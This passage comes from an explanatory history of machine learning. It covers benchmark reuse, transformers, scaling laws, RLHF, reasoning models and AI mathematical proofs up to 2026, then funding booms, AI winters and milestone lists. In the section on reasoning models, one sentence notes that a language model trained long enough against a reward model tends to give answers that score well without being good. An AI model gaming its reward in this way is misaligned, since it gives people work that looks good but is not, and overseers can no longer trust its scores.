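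By then, researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the same ImageNet pictures. Statisticians warn against this because a design can score well by fitting the quirks of one test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked despite breaking this rule.

To check how well shared data sets had worked, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing networks on them. First-guess accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they estimated was equal to about five years of progress, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed. If years of reuse had favored designs that merely suited the old pictures, the newest networks should have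 lost the most accuracy, but they did not.

The size of the drop depended on which pictures went into the new test. Recht's team asked online workers whether each picture matched its label. On a version limited to pictures that at least 70% of the workers accepted, the eleven best networks lost only 0.5 to 0.8 points of top-5 accuracy, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. A slight change in selection was therefore enough to lower scores sharply, which supports Hand's warning that a laboratory score may not hold elsewhere. The stable ranking counts against the stronger suggestion that the differences between methods are an illusion. However, the new pictures came from the same website as many of the old ones, so the change was much smaller than the one a bank faces when its borrowers change.

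## Transformers, scale and reasoning models, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 the best systems for translating text were mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read a sentence one word at a time. Researchers had improved them by adding attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on any word in the sentence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept the attention and removed the recurrence.

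### Attention in a three-word sentence

A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. It multiplies this list by three sets of learned weights to get three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, a token's query represents the information that would help to interpret it, its key represents the kind of information it can offer other tokens, and its value represents that information.

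For example, if these lists have two numbers each, the query of "sat" in the sentence "the cat sat" might be (1, 2). To find how much "sat" should draw on each word, the network multiplies this query by the word's key, number by number, and adds the products. For "cat", whose key is (1, 1), the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The network then divides each score by the square root of the list length, here √2, because longer lists tend to produce larger scores, which make training harder. Finally, it applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each result and divides each of these values by their total, giving positive weights that add up to 1.

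| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.088 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.734 | (0, 4) |
| sat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.178 | (2, 2) |

The result for "sat" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.088 × (1, 0) + 0.734 × (0, 4) + 0.178 × (2, 2), or (0.44, 3.29). Most of it comes from "cat", so later layers receive a description of "sat" that also reflects who was sitting. For all the words at once, the calculation is

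Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V are tables with one row per word for the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key.

A network that predicts the next word must not use that word as input, so when it works on "cat", it sets the score for "sat" to minus infinity, which gives "sat" a weight of zero. Attention ignores word order, so the transformer adds a pattern of numbers to each word's list that depends on the word's position. The 2017 model used lists of 512 numbers and ran eight sets of queries, keys and values side by side, so that each could pick up a different kind of relation between words. It had six layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation.

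### Why the transformer suited parallel hardware

An LSTM can't start on the tenth word of a text until it has finished the ninth, which wastes much of the capacity of a graphics chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once. A transformer layer scores all pairs of words together, so the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the length of the text. During training, a transformer can predict every word of a text at the same time, because the correct earlier words are already available. It loses this advantage when generating text, because each new word depends on the ones before it.

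For a text of n words, each represented by a list of d numbers, an attention layer needs roughly n²d operations and a recurrent layer roughly nd². With 50 words and lists of 512 numbers, attention needs about 1.3 million operations and recurrence about 13 million. With 5,000 words, attention needs about ten times as many operations as recurrence. But it connects the first word to the last in one step, whereas a recurrent network must carry the signal through every word in between.

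On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a scale that measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, which combined the outputs of several networks, had scored 26.4. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that the transformer used less than a third of that system's training compute. Training it for the equivalent English-to-French test took three and a half days on eight graphics processors. This advance is hard to credit to either ideas or hardware alone, because much of the idea's value came from how well it used the hardware.

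### Pretraining, GPT-2 and GPT-3

A model can learn to predict the next word from text alone, because the text contains the answers, whereas a translation model needs pairs of sentences that people have already translated. For each word, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word that actually came next. If "the cat sat" is followed by "on", the loss is 0.69 if the model gave "on" a probability of 0.5, and 3.00 if it gave 0.05. Pretraining reduces the average loss over a huge collection of text. To predict well across such a collection, a model has to pick up grammar, facts and some reasoning, because all of them affect which word comes next.

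OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on the text of about 8 million web pages. Nobody had trained it to summarise, but when given an article followed by "TL;DR", it would attempt a summary, since people on the web write summaries after those letters. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb given earlier. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without changes to its weights.

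GPT-3 showed how much the apparent pace of progress depends on what one measures. Across the eight model sizes OpenAI trained, loss fell smoothly as size increased, but arithmetic improved much more abruptly. The largest model added two-digit numbers almost without error, while the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, was right only about half the time.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many trained models. A common form is

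L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, each doubling of the parameters cuts the second term by 21% and each doubling of the data cuts the third by 18%, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

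Training a language model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind advised increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which was not adjusted to the length of each run and so made training on less data look worse than it was.

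To test their advice, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Their formula gives these losses:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

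Gopher was far too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla, a quarter of its size, did better on most tests. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants in the Chinchilla scaling law did not fit Hoffmann's own data well, but their corrected version still supported increasing model size and training data in about equal proportion.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT and GPT-4

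A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Early in 2022, OpenAI described a remedy in three stages. People wrote model answers, and GPT-3 trained on them. Then raters compared pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r such that

probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

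This has the same form as the Elo formula for rating chess players. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, applied the same approach to a newer model and added a chat window. The release is a milestone more because it brought language models to public attention than because of any technical advance. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, but reported that it had accurately predicted the final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez later argued that this ranking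 was too high because the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI published few details of how it trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own training method in January 2025, when it released a comparable model called R1.

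The method starts with a pretrained model and problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failed one gets about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. Like Michie's matchboxes, the method credits every step of a successful attempt, including the useless ones, and relies on many repetitions to separate the useful steps from the rest. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be near the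 limit of its ability.

In one experiment, DeepSeek used only this kind of training to raise a model's score on a demanding American school mathematics contest from about 16% to over 70%. The model's answers grew much longer during training, although the training did not reward length. It had begun to check its work and try other approaches.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check answers easily and reliably, by comparing a number with the right one or running code against tests. No comparable check exists for an essay or a business plan. A developer can score these with a reward model, but a language model trained against one for long enough tends to produce answers that score well without being good.

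Proofs are harder to check than numbers, since a correct conclusion can follow from a faulty argument. Lean solves this problem for proofs written in its language by having a small program verify every step. Anthropic reports that writing Lean also seems to help Claude look for new results, using partial proofs to test its ideas much as it would use a numerical simulation.

### The record to December 2026

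The time given in the last column is how long people had been working on the problem.

| Date | Result | System | Human part | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Accurate prediction of protein structures | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 | Design of the network, decades of laboratory measurements | About 50 years |
| July 2025 | Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad | Models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic | Setting and marking the problems | None, as the problems were new |
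| September 2026 | Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Internal Claude model | The 1995 proof, occasional instructions | About 21 years since the first proposal to do it |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude model | Levent Alpöge chose the approach | 167 years |
| November 2026 | Proof of VP ≠ VNP | Internal Claude model, and separately an OpenAI model | Anthropic's paper names the model as its author | 47 years |

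A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicted this shape by using attention to relate the amino acids to one another, and it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured. In a contest on unpublished structures, its typical error in the position of the chain was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

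In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to Lean proofs. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their proofs in English within the contest's two sessions, which total nine hours. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Lean's chronology also lists a gold for Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover, both of which used Lean.

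Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so the 2026 result checked known mathematics. The work was hard because Lean accepts no gaps, and very little of the theory behind the proof had been written in Lean. According to Anthropic, dozens of copies of Claude took 11 days in August to write 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. In early attempts they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after switching to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally told them which part to do next.

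*FLT* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, confirms that the code passes the checks. Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant for a similar project, in which he had promised only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s. The post adds that the work shows almost nothing new about the theorem, which number theorists already believed, but a great deal about how quickly computers can now check the rest of the literature.

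### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs and equals zero at the negative even numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that before the proof of the full hypothesis, AI had shown that the relevant zeros lie within 3/8 of the predicted line. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calling the quasi-Riemann result a "colossal shock" and the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking.

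Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the full proof with Claude late on 15 November, as Mint reports, and released it five days later. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge on how they divided the work. Alpöge had seen two very different ideas combine in a simplified setting and steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then "far outpaced" him.

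The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem about functions. That argument relies on zeros that repeat many times, which can be found by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to differentiation, so Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of about √X transformations, known as theta lifts, to study the primes up to X.

The proof took up 17 million lines of Lean. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community also used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would not establish it. All this took one day, but people have been slower to understand the proof. Fields Medalist James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully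 understood it. The proof has since been compressed to 300,000 lines or fewer, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

Humans may also have contributed more than the credits show, since Claude drew on more than a century of work by number theorists. It is also uncertain how long the problem would have stayed open without Claude. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI, though the draft, at more than 900 pages, still has gaps.

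### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both extend to larger tables, and the number of products rises quickly with the table's size. A 13 × 13 table has more than six billion, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The minus signs in the determinant make a shortcut possible. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no efficient shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications.

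Claude's proof shows that the number of steps needed to compute the permanent of an n × n table grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of (log n)^(4/3), according to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. This is eventually more than any polynomial n^k, which equals 2 to the power of k log n, because (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every fixed k. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3 (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true minimum could still be far higher than either proof shows.

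Two laboratories reached the same result on the same day, which suggests that the advance came from a general rise in the ability of such models, not from one lucky attempt. The result does not bring researchers close to solving the larger P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, because the new technique does not cover the things that ordinary computers can do and arithmetic circuits can't. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle that problem soon.

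### Open problems instead of human scores

Chess ratings, ImageNet error rates and bar-exam results compare a program with people who can already do the task. The Olympiad organisers also already had solutions before the models started. The Riemann hypothesis had no solution to compare with and no human score to match. AlphaFold 2 falls in between, because laboratories had measured the structures but kept them from the contestants.

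The change in kind was more gradual than the events of November suggest. AlphaTensor found new ways to multiply matrices in 2022. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known question of Paul Erdős about distances between points in May 2026, and this was the first time a language model had solved a problem that well known. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October the company released hundreds of results at once.

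Unlike benchmarks, open problems can't saturate as a measure of progress, but they have no common scale. A problem may have stood for 50 years because it was very hard or because few people tried it, so its age doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty. The successes are also a selected sample, and a list of them doesn't show how often the model failed. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, counts 372 problems solved in the October release but adds that these were under 10% of those the model had tried, which implies that it tried more than 3,700.

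The selection objection is weaker for problems that people singled out beforehand. As thezvi points out, one could suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, until it solved the one people had most often named in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, even sceptical computer scientists would have taken solutions to Millennium Problems as a warning sign of very powerful AI.

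These results are much weaker evidence about abilities outside mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would be a natural result of training on answers a computer can check. In physics, theories also have to agree with experiments, which no amount of computing can replace. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

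## Funding booms and "AI winters": whether the record runs in cycles

Many popular histories describe AI research as a cycle in which researchers promise too much, sponsors pay, the results disappoint, and the money disappears in an "AI winter". If that is right, growth measured during a boom overstates the long-run rate of progress.

Wikipedia lists two major AI winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. An Open University course gives a similar account of the first, in which cuts in US government funding greatly slowed research in the early 1970s. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, disputes that account in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). He notes that AI researchers who write histories of their field, such as Michael Wooldridge, also organise them around changes in government funding.

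### ALPAC, Lighthill and the US Congress

Machine translation lost its funding first. In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the head of the National Science Foundation. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), included tests of how well people could use translated Russian scientific papers. According to the report, readers of uncorrected computer translations in physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The comprehension gap shrank to 13% when a person had corrected the computer's output, but machine translation had been meant largely to avoid human labour.

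Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee did not advocate spending on further machine-translation research. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful. This is the clearest case of a review stopping a line of research. But the report came eight years before the first winter supposedly began, in a decade that most histories treat as a golden age.

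The best-known setback for the field in Britain was a report by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. The chairman of the Science Research Council, which funded most university science, had asked him for an independent assessment. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) set out to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading its literature. He divided the research into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which was mostly robot building. He supported work in the first two areas if it stayed close to its applications, but saw little future in the bridge.

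One of his criticisms concerned the combinatorial explosion. If a program that looks for proofs has ten choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time, so faster hardware alone would not make the method practical.

McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* says that Lighthill's report was meant to help the council judge requests for money. Haigh goes further and says it was intended to justify withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered him at the outset, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was tied to practical problems, so he might have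 reached the same verdict without any steering. Either way, the report is weak evidence that AI as a whole had stalled.

Cuts followed in Britain, mainly in robotics. The computer scientist Roger Needham had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but in 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer carried out a new review of British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

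It is unclear whether Lighthill influenced American sponsors, who had other reasons to cut back. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried about military influence over universities and barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from funding work without direct military relevance. Haigh dates the law to 1973, but Olazaran places a similar rule, the Mansfield Amendment, in the defence budget for 1970. He adds that growth in US science funding had already slowed from about 1965. These changes affected all subjects, so they don't show that sponsors had lost faith in AI. AI was unusually exposed because ARPA reportedly spent more on it than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford.

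### Haigh's test of the first winter

Haigh looked for signs of a winter outside these few laboratories. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had a special interest group for AI called SIGART. Its membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, growing about 19% a year. From 1973 to mid-1978, supposedly the worst years, it grew from 1,241 to 3,500, or about 23% a year. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

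Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often a phrase appears in a large collection of printed text. Use of "artificial intelligence" stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, during the golden age, then recovered by 1970 and rose steadily until 1980. Haigh concludes that there was no first winter. He suggests that any cuts fell hardest on the leading laboratories, whose researchers were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs.

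Both measures show the size of a community and the public interest in it, but not whether programs were getting better or how much money researchers had. Anyone interested in AI could join SIGART, so its membership could rise while the best-known laboratories were losing grants, as Haigh acknowledges.

Some of the growth also came from the expansion of computing in general. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science awarded in the United States rose from 2,388 to 15,121 in the decade to 1980–81, according to Haigh's next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). That is about 20% a year, close to SIGART's growth of about 21% a year between 1969 and 1978. AI may therefore have only kept its share of a fast-growing subject, but even that is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

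### The expert-systems boom and the slump after it

Haigh accepts that the second winter happened. It followed the boom in expert systems. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, tested them on cases, and went back to the specialist to correct the rules that had caused mistakes. The showpiece was XCON, which worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from DEC. It began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year.

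Governments also invested. Japan announced its ten-year, $850 million Fifth Generation project in 1981. In 1983 DARPA, as ARPA was now called, began the Strategic Computing programme, a ten-year plan whose test cases included a self-driving military vehicle. Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, puts its cost at $1 billion.

At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles failed, startups closed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. Much of it came true. DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies found that programs meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its programs.

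This slump lasted far longer than the six years in the standard story, which ends it in 1993. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* (2024). By 2010, printed mentions of artificial intelligence had fallen to less than a third of their peak frequency.

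The drop in printed mentions overstates the slump, because some of the work continued under other names. Companies went on using rule-based programs but called them "business logic". Galanos reports that a 1989 plan to extend Strategic Computing replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" among its goals. Galanos objects to the metaphor of seasons for this reason, and cites two historians of the programme who found that its grand aims went through a winter but its components did not. Many of those components ended up in cars and medical devices. The slump was also not universal, since AI publications and funding rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

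Without the first winter, the record contains one full boom and bust, plus an earlier collapse confined largely to machine translation, which is too little to establish a regular cycle. Hype also doesn't always end in collapse. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, went from a disputed idea to the basis of many startups at about the same time as expert systems did, and companies such as Oracle grew rich on them.

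### Whether a book killed neural networks

In the usual account of neural networks' own AI winter, Rosenblatt made extravagant claims for the perceptron, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book exposed limits such as its failure on exclusive-or, and funding disappeared until the 1980s. Papert (1988) called this a "romantic story" in which he had been given a role. Minsky had been more willing to credit the book with ending perceptron research. He told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those".

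Olazaran interviewed people from both camps in 1989 and found that most of the decline came before the book. By the mid-1960s Widrow had turned from neural networks to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. A group at Stanford Research Institute lost its neural network funding in 1966 and moved to Shakey, a robot controlled by symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols.

Rosenblatt carried on, but with little money. Marvin Denicoff, who helped run grants at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before the book appeared. Denicoff's office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, whereas ARPA could give millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt also could not get a security clearance because he had opposed the Korean War, though the Navy had still managed to work with him.

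Olazaran calls Minsky and Papert's book the "last push" in a crisis that was already serious by 1965 or 1966. The two may still have contributed to the crisis before the book came out, because many of their arguments were well known by then. Papert later acknowledged that part of their motive was to stop money and effort from going into neural networks.

Exaggerated publicity is a poor explanation for the loss of funding. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a perceptron to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The report followed a demonstration in which a simulated perceptron judged whether a square was on the left or the right, and got 97 out of 100 correct. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed equally wild predictions in an article about the robot Shakey, including some that Minsky denied having made, yet Olazaran thinks the article helped the robot's builders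 get money.

Proofs about a single layer of adjustable weights discredited neural networks of every kind. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading of the debate resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, which by then controlled the field's money and positions of authority. That explains why a narrow result was taken so broadly. But because Olazaran's approach treats technical superiority as an outcome of disputes and never as the reason they are settled, it gives too little weight to the fact that neural network researchers had no satisfactory way to train hidden layers.

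Research continued through the 1970s in smaller groups, so "killed" is too strong. It was relatively stronger in Europe than in the United States, and much of it moved closer to psychology and neuroscience. Lighthill's report gave brain modelling as much attention as symbolic AI, and Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, the year Lighthill submitted the report.

### Whether progress followed the money

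If funding for AI drove technical progress, few important learning methods should date from the lean years.

| Years | Funding and interest | Learning methods from those years |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–80 | Supposed first winter | Werbos's thesis on backpropagation (1974), Stephen Grossberg's networks that learn without labels (1976), the Neocognitron (1979) |
| 1981–86 | Expert-systems boom | IBM's statistical speech recogniser (1984), the backpropagation paper in *Nature* (1986) |
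| 1987–93 | First years of the slump | Judea Pearl's book on Bayesian networks (1988), temporal-difference learning (1988), convolutional networks that read digits (1989), TD-Gammon (1992) |
| 1994–2010 | Rest of the slump | Practical boosting (1995), the LSTM (1997), random forests (2001) |

The table lists only methods that later proved important, so it can't give a rate of progress. But every period has at least one, and the boom years don't stand out. Pearl's networks, which link beliefs to observations and update their probabilities as data arrive, helped to change AI. Within a few years of Pearl's book, many leading researchers had adopted probability in place of strict logic.

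A likely reason for the mismatch is that most AI funding in the 1980s went to hand-written rules, while much of the work on learning had other sponsors and other names. Haigh describes how IBM, which did not think of the work as AI, took up speech recognition in the 1970s as a possible market for its mainframes. Its group extended Markov's method to model which words tend to follow which, and trained the model partly on 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 the system could recognise 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process one sentence.

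Machine translation is the best evidence that funding cuts can do harm. Progress was slow for two decades after the ALPAC report of 1966, until IBM applied its statistical methods to translation in the late 1980s. But those methods needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in 1966, so the cuts can't fully explain the slow progress. The lag between funding and results also makes booms and slumps harder to compare, since a student trained during a boom may publish an important paper during the slump.

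### Whether another bust is likely

In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh predicts that investors will be disappointed even if the technology lives up to its promises. Railways transformed the United States, but European investors paid for far too many of them, and by the 1880s J. P. Morgan could buy up struggling lines cheaply. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the most valuable company in the world. By the time Haigh wrote, it had dropped out of the top 50, despite higher sales and profits.

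Haigh also doubted the technology. He gave ChatGPT six altered versions of a well-known probability puzzle, and each time it wrongly advised the player to switch doors. He thought a system that excelled at faking intelligence was an unlikely basis for real intelligence. The proofs of 2026 have made that argument outdated, but his case about investors doesn't depend on it, because investors can lose money on a technology that works, as they did with the railways.

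The case against another winter starts from differences that Haigh himself lists. Before 2000, AI was mostly academic and government-funded, and it rarely left the laboratory. Now it is mostly commercial, and the big technology companies use it throughout their products. In 1970, a policy change at one agency could empty several laboratories, whereas commercial income disappears only if many customers stop paying. Companies whose main business relies on neural networks also have a reason to keep developing them when one product fails. Amazon lost tens of billions of dollars on its Alexa voice assistant and cut it back, while investment in generative AI kept growing.

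Revenue only partly protects a field from a funding collapse. Expert-systems companies had paying customers, but their market still collapsed once the cost of upkeep became clear. Much of the recent money has also come from investors betting on future capabilities, and Haigh saw few companies with large proven savings from generative AI. He was writing when reasoning models were still new, so his observation may already be out of date. Revenue can prevent another collapse only if customers pay enough to cover the cost of building and running the models once investors stop making up the difference.

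A bust would probably slow research more today than it did in 1987. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber could develop the LSTM during a slump because the work needed ideas and modest computers. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, and Haigh cites expectations of more than $1 billion for each model of the next generation. Research that depends on such sums is much more vulnerable to funding cuts than the work behind most of the methods in the table was.

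## Milestone lists and tests for sudden jumps

The number of milestones listed for each period depends partly on who compiled the list, when they did it and which records they used. A list still seems to record progress more directly than funding or conference attendance does, because every entry is an achievement.

### What the lists contain

Wikipedia's timeline of machine learning is typical. Volunteers edit it, and it gives no rule for what belongs. It has 52 entries:

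| Period | Entries |
|---|---|
| Before 1950 | 6 |
| 1950s | 5 |
| 1960s | 3 |
| 1970s | 4 |
| 1980s | 10 |
| 1990s | 6 |
| 2000s | 3 |
| 2010s | 10 |
| 2020–24 | 5 |

By this count, the 1980s were as productive as the 2010s and more than three times as productive as the 2000s. However, three of the ten entries for the 1980s describe work by one researcher, Stevo Bozinovski, and without them the decade is barely ahead of the 1990s. Bozinovski has a fourth entry for 1976, while Samuel and Minsky have two entries each.

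Fame also affects the list. Eight of the ten entries for the 2010s describe work at Google, IBM or Facebook. These companies did a lot of important research, but they also had the means to publicise it. One of the eight entries is an internal Google platform for predicting user behaviour that few people remember.

Milestone lists vary with who compiles them. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of machine learning* starts in 1642 with Blaise Pascal's adding machine and has 16 entries before 1950. One of them is John Snow's 1854 map of cholera deaths in London, which the compiler counts as an early success of the nearest-neighbour method. The list also includes the claim that Samuel's program played checkers at championship level, which Schaeffer's account of the matches contradicts.

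Milestones are also hard to date because an idea, its publication and its first success can be years apart. Timelines Wiki has entries on backpropagation for 1970, 1974, 1981 and 1986. If a list includes only one of these dates, the choice determines whether the method falls in the supposed first AI winter or in the boom of the 1980s.

Written criteria help, but they don't remove the bias towards recent work. In June 2026, Epoch AI's database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 later ones. Its staff took the early models mainly from textbooks and reviews, but they now watch for new releases and add the most prominent within days. The ratio of 15 to 1 therefore reflects both real growth and a more thorough search for recent models. Also, few of the pattern recognition programs of the 1960s, whose scores Munson thought nobody could compare, would qualify by setting a record on a recognised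 benchmark.

### How forgetting can look like acceleration

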